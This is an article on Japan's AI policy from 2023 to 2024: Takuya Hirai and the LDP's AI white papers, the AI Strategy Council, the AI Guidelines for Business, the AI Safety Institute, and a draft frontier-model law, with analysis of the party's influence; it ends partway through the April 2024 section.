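# Takuya Hirai, the LDP's AI White Papers and the Japanese Government's AI Strategy Council and Business Guidelines

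## Hirai, the party's AI team and the white paper of April 2023

Takuya Hirai, born in 1958, is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led most of Japan's governments since 1955. He heads the party's work on digital policy. A project team under him published white papers on artificial intelligence in April 2023 and April 2024. Both were party recommendations to the government and had no legal force. At the time, Japan was deciding how much to govern AI through voluntary guidance and how much through law. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government stayed with guidance. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025), a government study group issued an interim report in February 2025, and a general AI law followed later that year.

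Hirai worked for the advertising company Dentsu and ran a regional broadcaster before he entered the House of Representatives in 2000, according to a conference biography, TEAMZ's *平井 卓也*. Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga gave him the digital portfolio in autumn 2020. *HIRAI Takuya*, a profile from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, also lists responsibility for information technology policy and for the national number system used in tax and social security. When the Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021, Hirai became Japan's first digital minister. He held the post for about a month, until Suga's cabinet left office on 4 October. By May 2023 he headed the LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters).

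Masaaki Taira, another LDP member of the House of Representatives who later became digital minister himself, chaired the AI team, and Hirai oversaw it. A party news item of 11 May 2023, which the blogger nishio reposted in translation, reports that two project teams, both chaired by Taira, handed their papers to Kishida. It mentions Hirai as head of the body to which both teams belonged, but it is unclear whether he was in the room. Others also did much of the public explaining in 2023. Taira announced the party's approval on social media, and Akihisa Shiozaki, the AI team's executive director, presented the proposals at a Tokyo conference that summer. CNET Japan covered his talk, and nishio reposted it as *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*.

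Hirai's own recorded remarks on AI risk come from much later. On 13 October 2026 he opened the first meeting of the renamed AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed members on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Hirai said that recent attacks had very probably involved AI. He added that people who routinely use AI and people who do not will differ in how much danger they sense in it, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026), in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取*. These remarks concern a threat and include no call for binding rules. The white papers' positions on regulation belong to the party and its team, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to Hirai himself.

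### How an LDP proposal reaches the government

A proposal of this kind starts with hearings, at which civil servants and outside specialists brief the party's legislators. A project team then writes up its recommendations and sends them to the Policy Research Council, the LDP's central policy body. The digital headquarters sits under this council, as the cover of its general digital strategy, *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023), shows. The council's approval turns a team's text into party policy. When the council gave its approval in 2023, Taira announced that the AI paper and a companion paper on web3 (blockchain-based services) "are now LDP policies".

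As the last step, the two teams submitted their papers to Kishida at the Prime Minister's Office on 9 May 2023. In other years the headquarters has submitted its annual strategy to the digital minister. Taira, who had once worked under the headquarters, received its proposal as minister on 20 May 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). His successor received the next one on 21 May 2026, according to the agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). The route has barely changed since 2023. The cover of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) shows the same chain of council and headquarters, with a standing subcommittee on AI and web3 in place of the project team.

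None of this obliged a ministry to act, but Kishida was president of the LDP as well as prime minister, so the paper reached him as his own party's settled policy. The government's new AI Strategy Council first met two days after the handover. Its members, listed in the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), included two experts who had spoken to the party team and a lawyer who had helped write the party's white paper.

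This route makes it hard to work out who wanted what, because the LDP keeps speakers and their remarks at its policy meetings private so that members will argue freely. A group of "reverse mentors", young people whom the party had asked for criticism, complained in the LDP's *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言* that the digital headquarters published almost none of its materials and that outsiders could not tell what became of the problems raised at its meetings. Taira's team was more open and printed a list of everyone it had heard, but what the legislators said to one another remains unknown.

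### Soft law and hard law

Soft law is guidance that firms follow voluntarily, such as principles, codes of conduct and technical standards. Hard law is legislation that binds them, usually backed by a regulator and penalties. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a guideline can gain force when customers write it into contracts or courts use it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. Still, a firm doesn't break a statute merely by ignoring a guideline.

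Japan had relied on soft law for AI since 2019, when a government council on innovation strategy adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Official policy that year settled on a non-regulatory, non-binding approach to avoid obstructing innovation. No statute dealt with AI in general, and AI used in medicine or transport fell under the existing laws of those fields. Taira's team gave this account itself, then asked whether the approach could continue after the arrival of ChatGPT.

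### How the team wrote the paper

The LDP set up the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team held its first hearing that day and its seventh on 23 March. The team's full draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is dated 30 March and lists the hearings in an appendix.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
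| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | Strategy for Japan | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
| 22 February | How to regulate in the new era | An industry association for AI contract review; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | Progress and problems of AI; risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
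| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

The list of speakers leans heavily towards people who build, sell or study AI, and includes no trade union, consumer group or foreign regulator. That fits the paper's main theme, the risk that Japan will fall behind. It also makes the passages on legislation more surprising, because few of the speakers had an obvious interest in asking for new laws.

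Those passages partly reflect the work of five outside experts, who formed a working group to sort the issues and help with the writing. Four were lawyers: Sanbe of Atsumi & Sakai, Atsushi Okada of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Keiji Tonomura of Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, and Masaharu Koyano, who ran the group's secretariat. The fifth, Takuya Kudo, came from the consultancy McKinsey. *AI White Paper* (Sanbe, 2023), a notice from Sanbe's firm, describes the published draft as including the working group's recommendations. Party policy was thus already hard to separate from the lawyers' drafting in 2023, a year before volunteers from the group outlined a law of their own.

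In April the team issued a final summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), with the same five chapters as the draft. It also issued an English version, the Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023). The reasoning below follows the longer March text, whose recommendations are substantially the same as those in the English summary.

### What the paper recommended

Most of the paper is about catching up with other countries. The team cited a world ranking of digital competitiveness that put Japan 29th of 63 countries, and a survey in which about 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% in the United States. Authors in Japan accounted for 1.5% of the previous year's papers at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. The US government had announced $2.6 billion for a shared platform of computing power and data, and the British government £900 million for supercomputing.

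Japan had adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it every year up to "AI Strategy 2022", but it planned no 2023 edition, only a single chapter on AI in a broader innovation plan. So the team first asked for a new national strategy, written quickly and on a scale that would give Japan an edge over other countries. It also asked for a *shireitō* (literally "control tower"), a government body to lead AI policy, with enough staff and with advice from experts and companies in Japan and abroad.

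Many of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model (a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) in the short term using only domestic resources. The team therefore recommended that Japan first build on foreign models, to gain experience and develop applications, while continuing to invest in basic capability at home.

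Computing power was the bottleneck. The draft cites research in which the performance of foundation models rises sharply once training uses somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Very few organisations worldwide could supply that much, a single training run could take months, and a good model needs repeated runs. The team proposed a pool of computing power that companies, universities and public bodies could share, modelled on an existing cloud service at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state research institute. It also proposed support for the design of high-performance chips, and more Japanese text and public data for training because foreign image generators depicted Japan poorly.

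The team wanted the government to be an early customer for AI and to start pilot projects at once, such as using AI to draft ministers' answers for parliament or check application forms for gaps. It recommended that companies retrain staff and that larger firms have an executive responsible for AI and data.

The same chapter of the white paper asked the government to deepen discussion of forms of corporate AI governance that would encourage experimentation as well as manage risk, and to draw up guidelines "if necessary". The party saw such guidelines as a way to make managers less nervous about using AI. Two ministries issued guidelines for business a year later.

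### The chapter on regulation

The last chapter, "A New Approach to AI Regulations", starts from events abroad. As the team told it, the European Union had been drafting a law since about 2019 that sorts AI risks into four classes and regulates each according to its severity. Members of both parties in the US Congress had been working on bills about human rights and security over the same period, and the two sides were trying to make their rules compatible. China already had binding rules in force. The team grouped the risks under discussion in these places into three types:

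- **Harm to human rights, health and safety.** The examples include the use of AI in crime, the exploitation of children or disabled people, invasions of privacy, and surveillance of citizens by authoritarian states.
- **Threats to national security.** Here the team listed military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology abroad, disinformation, and AI products with hidden spying functions.
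- **Improper interference in democracy.** This covers foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of machine-written comments on draft laws.

Nearly everything here is a way of misusing AI. The developers of the most capable models are not treated as a group that needs its own rules, although the lawyers' outline targeted them in 2024.

The white paper then argues for reconsidering soft law. AI products were increasingly crossing borders, security risks were growing, and the leading foundation models ran mostly on American and European platforms, which Japanese firms were going to depend on, as the paper itself advised. Under those conditions, the team argued, the risks of deliberately choosing a framework entirely different from those of Europe and the US would in time outweigh the benefits. The team had warned earlier in the paper that Japan's AI market could end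 up isolated if the country drifted too far from the international debate.

The argument is reasonable but has weaknesses. The team put no figure on the cost of isolation and named no Japanese product that foreign rules had shut out. It also treated Europe and the US as moving in the same direction. If they diverged, Japan would have no common Western framework to match and would have to choose between them or develop its own. The argument also doesn't show that Japan needed a statute. The team claimed only that an *entirely* different framework would be unwise, and a country can stay close to its partners through shared standards.

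The recommendation is narrower than the argument. The white paper recommends that the government analyse the rules being considered in the EU, the US, China and elsewhere, and examine concretely the fields in which "measures including legal regulation" seem necessary, namely serious violations of human rights, national security and interference in the democratic process. The English summary translates this phrase as "legal measures, including regulations", which makes legislation sound more settled than the Japanese does. A companion request was for Japan to take an active part in writing international rules, beginning with the G7 summit it was to host that May.

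The team was therefore asking for a study of law that might lead to legislation. It named no regulator and proposed no duties, penalties or deadline for a bill. In the same chapter, it warned that hard law alone could not keep pace with the technology, and said the government should combine it with guidelines and standards that officials could update as the technology changed. The team also wanted guidelines on AI in schools and on how copyright and other intellectual property law applied to generative AI. It pressed the government to deregulate faster by ending old rules that require paper documents or in-person inspections, and by making faster use of the "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets firms try out new services with some rules relaxed.

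## What the government adopted, May 2023 to April 2024

Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May 2023, the day he received the party's white papers. He was meeting young executives of AI companies, and told them that much depended on whether the government could keep pace with the field (Jiji Press, 2023, *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で*). Over the next year the government did most of what the party had recommended, but it wrote no new national AI strategy and made only a small start on legislation.

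### The council and the officials behind it

The council replaced a smaller panel, the AI Strategy Implementation Council. Yuichiro Anzai, a former president of Keio University, had chaired that panel, and a government chart of the new arrangements lists only two other members, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Atsushi Shinjo of Keio. The new council had eight:

- Yutaka Matsuo (chair), Yoshihiro Kawahara and Arisa Ema, all of the University of Tokyo
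- Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies disinformation at the International University of Japan
- Kitano, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, a content company
- Atsushi Okada, one of the lawyers who had helped to write the party's paper

The same eight were still on the council's list when it met in April 2024.

The council's role was to advise. Kishida said he wanted its conclusions to shape the annual innovation strategy, the government's main economic policy paper and Japan's position on international rules, but ministries kept the power to write rules and spend money. A separate AI Strategy Team coordinated the ministries. It was led by Hideki Murai, an LDP lawmaker and special adviser to Kishida, and its other members were all officials, from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the main ministries concerned and the privacy regulator. The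 team was formed slightly before the council. It first met on 24 April 2023, for 25 minutes, to discuss the use of ChatGPT in ministries and preparations for the G7, which Japan was chairing that year.

The council's first meeting, on 11 May, lasted 40 minutes. The Cabinet Office's minutes give the members' opinions without names. One member wanted to handle risks through soft law as far as possible. Another thought the choice between regulating and not regulating was becoming unproductive, and argued that reasonable rules could make business more predictable if they dealt with serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy. The party had picked out the same three fields, in the same order, for possible legislation. Okada attended and may well have made the remark.

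### The Tentative Summary

Fifteen days later the members published their first conclusions, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. They wrote as individual experts and offered the text to officials as a reference. The full Japanese version is optimistic. It counts the cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy among Japan's intangible assets because they have taught people to imagine living alongside machines. The members kept the existing "AI Strategy 2022" and the 2019 principles and added a list of new issues, rather than proposing the new national strategy the party had wanted.

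On risk, they called for "guardrails". They said developers, service providers and users should first assess their own risks. Where existing laws and guidelines cover a problem, the authorities should apply them and make them better known. The government should consider new measures only if those fall short, and should take account of what other countries are doing. The members applied this approach to seven concerns: leaks of confidential or personal information, crime made easier by AI, disinformation, cyberattacks, AI in schools, copyright and unemployment. For fraud using cloned voices, for example, they pointed to the fraud articles of the Penal Code. They proposed no new statute and phrased several of their suggestions as questions.

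This order works fairly well for misuse, since the police can prosecute a fraudster whatever tool he used, but it is less useful for regulating the companies that build the models. The members asked developers to disclose more about their training data and methods, and suggested that the government might approach the main developers directly. They also wanted any company that received public support for AI development to accept more responsibility for transparency and reliability. This condition gave the government some leverage over Japanese start-ups, but hardly any over the large American developers, which did not need its money.

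The members were much firmer about computing power. They wrote that supply in Japan fell overwhelmingly short of demand and that the government had to help expand it as fast as possible. The industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, had already told the council that he would start by using the previous fiscal year's supplementary budget to enlarge ABCI, the state research cloud on which the party had modelled its own proposal, and to support private companies. In July, Murai called computing power the government's "key priority", according to Reuters' *Japan needs computing power surge to stay in AI race* (2023). In February 2024, the industry ministry started GENIAC, a programme that helps developers of foundation models obtain computing power and find data, as Tsuruoka (2025), a ministry official, explained in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*.

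### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 was working separately on international rules. Its digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April 2023, where ChatGPT dominated discussion, according to Asia News Network (2023). The ministers agreed to make their countries' approaches to governing AI compatible and to create a forum on generative AI. Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders instructed their ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI Process" by the end of the year. 客観日本 (2023), a Japanese news site, traced that instruction to the Takasaki statement and to earlier work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Officials planned their first working meeting for 30 May, according to *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (Komiya, 2023).

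By December the G7 had agreed on a package that included guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, and further principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The package let each country put these into law or rely on voluntary action. Japan chose guidelines, as the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) notes.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

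Japan already had AI guidelines from two ministries. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had issued one set for AI research and development in 2017 and another for AI use in 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had added a third, on how companies should govern AI, and updated it in 2022. The Tentative Summary called for officials to consider revising such documents in light of generative AI. The two ministries merged all three, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), and each had its own expert panel discuss the text.

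The council discussed the guidelines on 21 December 2023 with Kishida present (Prime Minister's Office, *AI Strategy Council*, 2023). A public consultation from 20 January to 19 February 2024 drew 3,947 opinions (MIC, *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"*, 2024). The ministries had planned to publish in March, according to their *Outline of the draft "AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024). They presented version 1.0 to the council and published it on 19 April.

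The text has two volumes. The main part explains what kind of society the guidelines aim at and what companies should do to get there. The appendix explains how, with worked examples, a checklist and imaginary cases. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) divides the readers by their role:

- **AI developers** collect data, and train and test models.
- **AI providers** build a model into a product or service and supply it to others.
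- **AI business users** use that product or service in their work.

For example, a laboratory that trains a language model would be a developer, a software company that turns it into a claims-handling tool would be a provider, and an insurer that uses the tool would be a business user. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI outside business or those who only supply data.

Ten principles apply to all three roles. The ministries expect each company to apply seven of them itself: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They expect companies to work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education, fair competition and innovation. How much a company should do depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Under "safety", it should analyse the risks and prevent damage from uses outside the intended purpose, as far as it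 can control them. Under "transparency", it should tell those affected that it is using AI and what the system can and cannot do. The chapters for each role turn the principles into more specific tasks.

Another passage covers "advanced AI systems", which the ministries define as the most advanced ones, including cutting-edge foundation models. It brings the Hiroshima principles into Japanese guidance as twelve items. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect the systems against theft and insider threats, and, where feasible, mark AI-made content so that users can recognise it. Several of these tasks resemble duties that the lawyers around the party team wanted to make compulsory in their 2024 draft law. The ministries' outline doesn't specify how large a model must be, or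 how much computing it must involve, to count as advanced, so developers have to judge for themselves whether the passage applies.

Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalty under them. The ministries ask companies to act voluntarily, "using the Guidelines as one of their references", and the guidelines create no licences, reporting duties or inspections. Existing laws still apply, as the guidelines note, so a company that mishandles customers' data can face action under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. But a developer that does not disclose a dangerous flaw, and breaks no law in the process, risks only damage to its reputation and the loss of customers.

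The ministries hoped clear guidance would make companies less hesitant. MIC's *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) describes the aim as the "proactive development, provision, and use of AI to enhance competitiveness". The LDP had given much the same reason for guidelines a year earlier.

### The December recommendation and the AI Safety Institute

The party team made further requests before its next white paper, issuing an urgent recommendation in December 2023. Its list of meetings records the submission of an LDP proposal on the 7th. The team later wrote that the government had founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in line with the urgent recommendation. *AI Safety Institute*, a list of links on the blog tt-ai, dates the first press report of the plan to 16 December and reports of the founding to 15 February 2024. The institute's task was to work out how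 to evaluate the safety of AI. By early April it had a director, Akiko Murakami, who took part in a round table for the magazine *Japan Spotlight*.

The idea came from Britain and the United States, which had announced similar institutes around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, a month before the party recommended one. The party was proud that Japan was the third country in the world, and the first in Asia, to set one up. It also acknowledged that the institute had little so far, and in April 2024 it asked the government for the money and specialists to "breathe life into" it.

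### What became of each recommendation

The table covers the main requests of the 2023 white paper, plus the safety institute.

| Recommendation | What the government did by April 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New national AI strategy | Kept the strategy of 2022; the council added a summary of issues | Not taken up in this period |
| Body to lead AI policy | Created the AI Strategy Council and AI Strategy Team | Adopted |
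| Shared computing power | Funded the expansion of ABCI and support for companies; started GENIAC | Adopted |
| Guidelines for business, "if necessary" | Published version 1.0 | Adopted |
| Active part in international rules | Launched and led the Hiroshima AI Process | Adopted |
| Study of foreign rules and of fields that need legislation | Surveyed foreign debates; did not examine the three fields one by one | Adopted in part |
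| Safety institute (December 2023) | Founded AISI | Adopted |

"Adopted" here means the government took up a measure, but some of the work was far from finished. In April 2024, the party was still asking for a larger secretariat to support the AI Strategy Team and more capacity at ABCI.

The government also adopted some smaller requests. The Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2024) listed provisional guidelines for schools and an agreement among ministries on using generative AI in their own work. A government council on culture had produced an interpretation of how copyright law applies to AI.

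### Did the party's paper bring this about?

In its 2024 white paper, the LDP team called the 2023 edition "the beginning of everything" and the Big Bang of Japanese AI, and wrote that most of its recommendations had been realised. A chart in the same document describes them more cautiously as "realised or under way", which is about right as a count. It is much less certain whether the government acted because of the 2023 paper.

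The timing suggests party influence most strongly in the case of the leadership body. The team's draft, which called for a "control tower", dates from 30 March 2023. Murai's officials first met less than four weeks later, and Kishida announced the council on 9 May. The handover that day can't have prompted the announcement, because eight experts and several ministers met on the morning of the 11th and must have been invited earlier. The draft could have prompted it, but so could the G7 summit, for which the ministries needed to agree on a common position anyway.

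The team also had unusually good access to officials. The Cabinet Office briefed it about the council on the day the council first met. MIC and METI explained the draft guidelines to it on 26 January 2024, six days into the public consultation, and again on 13 March, the day before the ministries' expert panels met to review the revised text. Few of the people who submitted those 3,947 opinions probably met the officials in charge twice. But Japanese ministries routinely brief the governing party, and the team's list of meetings gives only topics and speakers. The meetings gave the legislators a chance to press for changes, but nobody has published a passage that changed as a result.

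Matsuo and Kitano had advised the party's team before they joined the council, and Matsuo spoke to the team again in November 2023 and March 2024. This overlap is limited evidence of the party's influence, because the government already knew Kitano from the council's predecessor and Matsuo was an obvious choice for any panel on AI.

The lawyers are a better lead, because Okada was not the only one who worked for both sides. 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要* (2024), MIC's minutes of that March meeting, lists seven further members of the working group on the guidelines, by surname only. Three of the names, Okada, Koyano and Tonomura, match the surnames of three of the four lawyers in the party's writing group, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Some of the same specialists were therefore probably shaping both the party's position and the government's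 text, although they could have carried ideas in either direction.

However, most of these measures had other causes. MIC traces the guidelines back to a G7 meeting that Japan hosted in 2016, and the ministries would have had to update three ageing documents after ChatGPT even without an LDP project team. The first money for computing power came from a budget that predated the white paper. Japan held the G7 presidency by rotation, and the digital ministers had agreed on a forum for generative AI more than a week before Kishida received the paper. The safety institute had British and American models, and AISI Japan (2025) begins its account of the institute's background with the Hiroshima AI Process.

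The party's paper probably sped up government action, most plausibly on the council, and the December recommendation may have done the same for the safety institute. It is hard to find a measure that would not have happened without the paper. Two recommendations could have shown more influence because the party went further than the ministries on them, but the government did least on these. They were a new national strategy and a concrete look at where Japan needed legislation. When the three fields for possible legislation came up at the council's first meeting, the members included the speaker's dislike of an either-or choice between hard and soft law in their summary, but did not single out the three fields for legislation. The council did not approve a study group on AI legislation until 19 July 2024, according to AI戦略会議's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024).

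## The party side's case for binding rules in 2024

On 16 February 2024, five outside experts close to the party presented Taira's team with their outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". This was months before the AI Strategy Council approved any study of legislation. The law would have placed legal duties, backed by penalties, on the developers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models of the day.

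Three of the five, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Masaharu Koyano, had helped write the 2023 white paper. The other two were Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, and the lawyer Hayato Maruta. Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), describe them as volunteers from the team's working group. The outline was therefore neither party policy nor a government bill. *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a newsletter from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the research arm of a Tokyo law firm, calls it a "private proposal".

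Press coverage made the plan sound closer to law. In February, Sugiyama and Komiya's Reuters article *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* cited the business daily Nikkei, which reported that the LDP planned to propose that the government introduce a law on generative AI within the year. Nikkei also reported that Taira's team would draft rules with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the February paper as one of two publications in early 2024 that "strongly signaled" new AI legislation in Japan.

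### Why the drafters wanted a law

The drafters first argued that the European Union, China and the United States were all moving towards hard law while Japan relied mainly on guidelines. The EU had reached a political deal on its AI Act in December 2023, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. China's rules on generative AI had been in force since August 2023 and required safety assessments of models that could sway public opinion. The case was weak for the United States, where President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, as the drafters acknowledged. The argument there depended on reporting rules that the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 for cloud companies whose customers train powerful models, with criminal penalties for violations.

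They then described two ways a Japan without such a law could get into trouble. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process launches a service in Japan that runs on its own frontier model. Japanese officials know nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so they can't assess the risk. The drafters warned that this could seriously endanger Japan's economic security.

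In the other scenario, the developer of an American or European model normally volunteers some information to the Japanese government. When something goes wrong, the developer deals first with the American and European authorities and gives them the details, because they have legal powers over it. Japanese officials find out later and less precisely, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

Both scenarios are about what the government would know. The 2023 white paper had focused more on how people might misuse AI. A law on frontier developers would do little about a deepfake made with a small, freely available model, but it could give officials the right to ask a developer questions and get answers.

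The scenario with the Western developer is the more convincing of the two because it could happen without any hostility, if a busy company had to answer regulators in Washington and Brussels first.

### How the draft law would have worked

The state would designate developers whose foundation models exceeded a certain scale or served certain purposes, and only those developers would have the new duties. According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the draft was not meant for small models or start-ups, whereas the government's guidelines applied to AI companies of any size.

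A designated developer would have to set up the staff and procedures to do seven things:

- test the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both internally and with outsiders, for example by red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses)
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
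- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them
- notify users when a service uses generative AI
- publish what its AI can do and where its limits are
- promote research on the risks of AI to society

The drafters took this list from the voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government in 2023, and printed the two side by side. They left out the American list's eighth item, a promise to develop AI that helps solve society's greatest problems, and loosened some of the wording. For example, the companies had promised watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images, but the Japanese duty requires only some way of notifying users.

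Voluntary pledges are difficult to turn into law because companies write them to be easy to keep. For example, a developer can meet a pledge to invest in cybersecurity by spending very little. The drafters therefore wanted companies or their trade associations to write and publish detailed standards, such as how often to run red-team tests and how well to protect model weights. Under this approach, known as "co-regulation", the state decides what companies must do and industry works out how. The EU's AI Act similarly leaves technical detail to standards bodies, and the drafters also cited an existing Japanese law on transparency in digital platform trading.

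Developers would report regularly on their compliance, either to the government or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute. Officials would review the reports, publish their assessment and, in some cases, call for corrections. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand more information and inspect the developer's premises.

The slides are inconsistent about what would lead to a penalty. The page on penalties provides for administrative fines and criminal punishment when a developer breaks its reporting duty or disobeys an order. The one-page summary at the end applies them to breaches of "duties" or orders, which seems to cover all seven duties. Under the narrower wording, a developer could skip its safety tests without penalty as long as it reported this honestly and then obeyed any orders from officials. A government working group outlined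 the narrower kind of penalties in November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

The drafters listed many points that they had not settled:

- how to measure scale and purpose, for example by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), the training data or whether the model is general-purpose
- whether the state should designate developers on its own initiative, and with what powers of investigation, or wait for them to notify it
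- whether to punish a developer that should have notified the state and did not
- whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan
- whether private bodies should set quality standards and certify developers
- whether developers should have to publish their reports
- how large the fines should be, which breaches should be crimes and when the law should start

The list even included whether the developers of foundation models needed to be regulated and whether regulating them was permissible. The slides were a starting point for a bill and would have needed a lot of work before a ministry could use them.

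### A developer that skips its safety tests

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in Japan without red-teaming it. A few weeks later, the developer discovers that criminals have used the model to break into a hospital's computers, and it fixes the weakness without telling anyone.

| | AI Guidelines for Business | 2024 draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any developer, with extra items for "advanced" systems | Only a developer that the state has designated |
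| No safety tests | Goes against the guidance | Breaks a legal duty |
| Silence about the break-in | Goes against the guidance | Breaks the duty to share information about risks |
| Regular report | None | The developer must account for its testing |
| What officials can do | Ask for an explanation | Demand information, inspect, call for corrections and publish their assessment |
| Possible sanction | None under the guidelines; existing laws still apply | Administrative fine or criminal punishment, amounts undecided |

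Under the guidelines, the developer may well face no consequences. If nobody outside the company connects the break-in with the model, the developer loses no customers and does not have to explain what happened.

Under the draft law, a developer that had run no tests would have to say so in its regular report. Officials could then tell it to run them and punish it if it refused. Leaving the fact out would break the reporting duty, which carries a penalty under either version of the text.

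But the draft would not have guaranteed an early warning, because it set no deadline for reporting an incident and didn't define what an incident was. The power to inspect after an incident is of little use until officials hear about it, and the next report might be months away. A rule requiring notice within a few days would have helped the hospital more than most of the seven duties.

### The objections

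Binding rules risked slowing innovation, and inspections and criminal penalties could have discouraged the AI companies whose investment Japan wanted. The proposal reduced this risk by exempting small developers and imposing duties that the largest American companies had already accepted voluntarily. For those companies, the rules would mostly have added paperwork. A Japanese developer that grew past the threshold would have had a harder time, because it would have needed to build the same procedures with far less money.

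Another objection is that detailed rules go out of date. Taira's team made this point in 2023 and again in the LDP's 2024 white paper. Co-regulation is a fairly good answer, because an industry body can rewrite a testing standard much faster than parliament can amend a law. But it doesn't help with the threshold. Developers were already getting more out of smaller models, so a limit based on the number of parameters could soon have missed some of the dangerous ones. Co-regulation also lets the regulated companies write their own standards. The drafters saw this problem and raised the possibility of involving other interested parties, as the EU does with its codes of conduct for online platforms, but left the matter open.

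The objection that Japan has little leverage over foreign firms is the hardest to answer. Japanese inspectors can't inspect a laboratory in California, and a fine works only if the state can collect it. The government has some leverage over Microsoft and Google, which have Japanese subsidiaries and many customers in the country. It would have much less over an unfamiliar company that served Japanese users from abroad. The outline gave officials no power to block such a company's model, and according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the draft did not envisage immediately banning particular models for their content. The draft was therefore weakest in the first of the drafters' own scenarios, and having industry write the standards would not have changed that.

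Public opinion was a smaller obstacle. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy KPMG, 77% of respondents in Japan thought that AI needed regulation, against 67% in the United States and 56% in China. Only 13% in Japan thought that existing rules made AI safe to use. The government later quoted these figures in its outline of the AI bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* (2025). Ogawa (2024), in *ＡＩ規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed Japanese businesses and surveyed citizens, and found that both widely accepted stricter rules for higher risks, though a company can accept that general principle and still object to being inspected.

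### What the party adopted in April

Taira's team heard from several likely targets of the law before it decided what to recommend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited in April 2023, Meta and Google had presented their work that autumn, and OpenAI returned on 8 February 2024, eight days before the drafters presented their outline. Afterwards the team heard from the AI Governance Association, an industry body, and on 7 March from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who has warned of the technology's extreme risks. Bengio and Matsuo shared a session on government policy for advanced AI systems.

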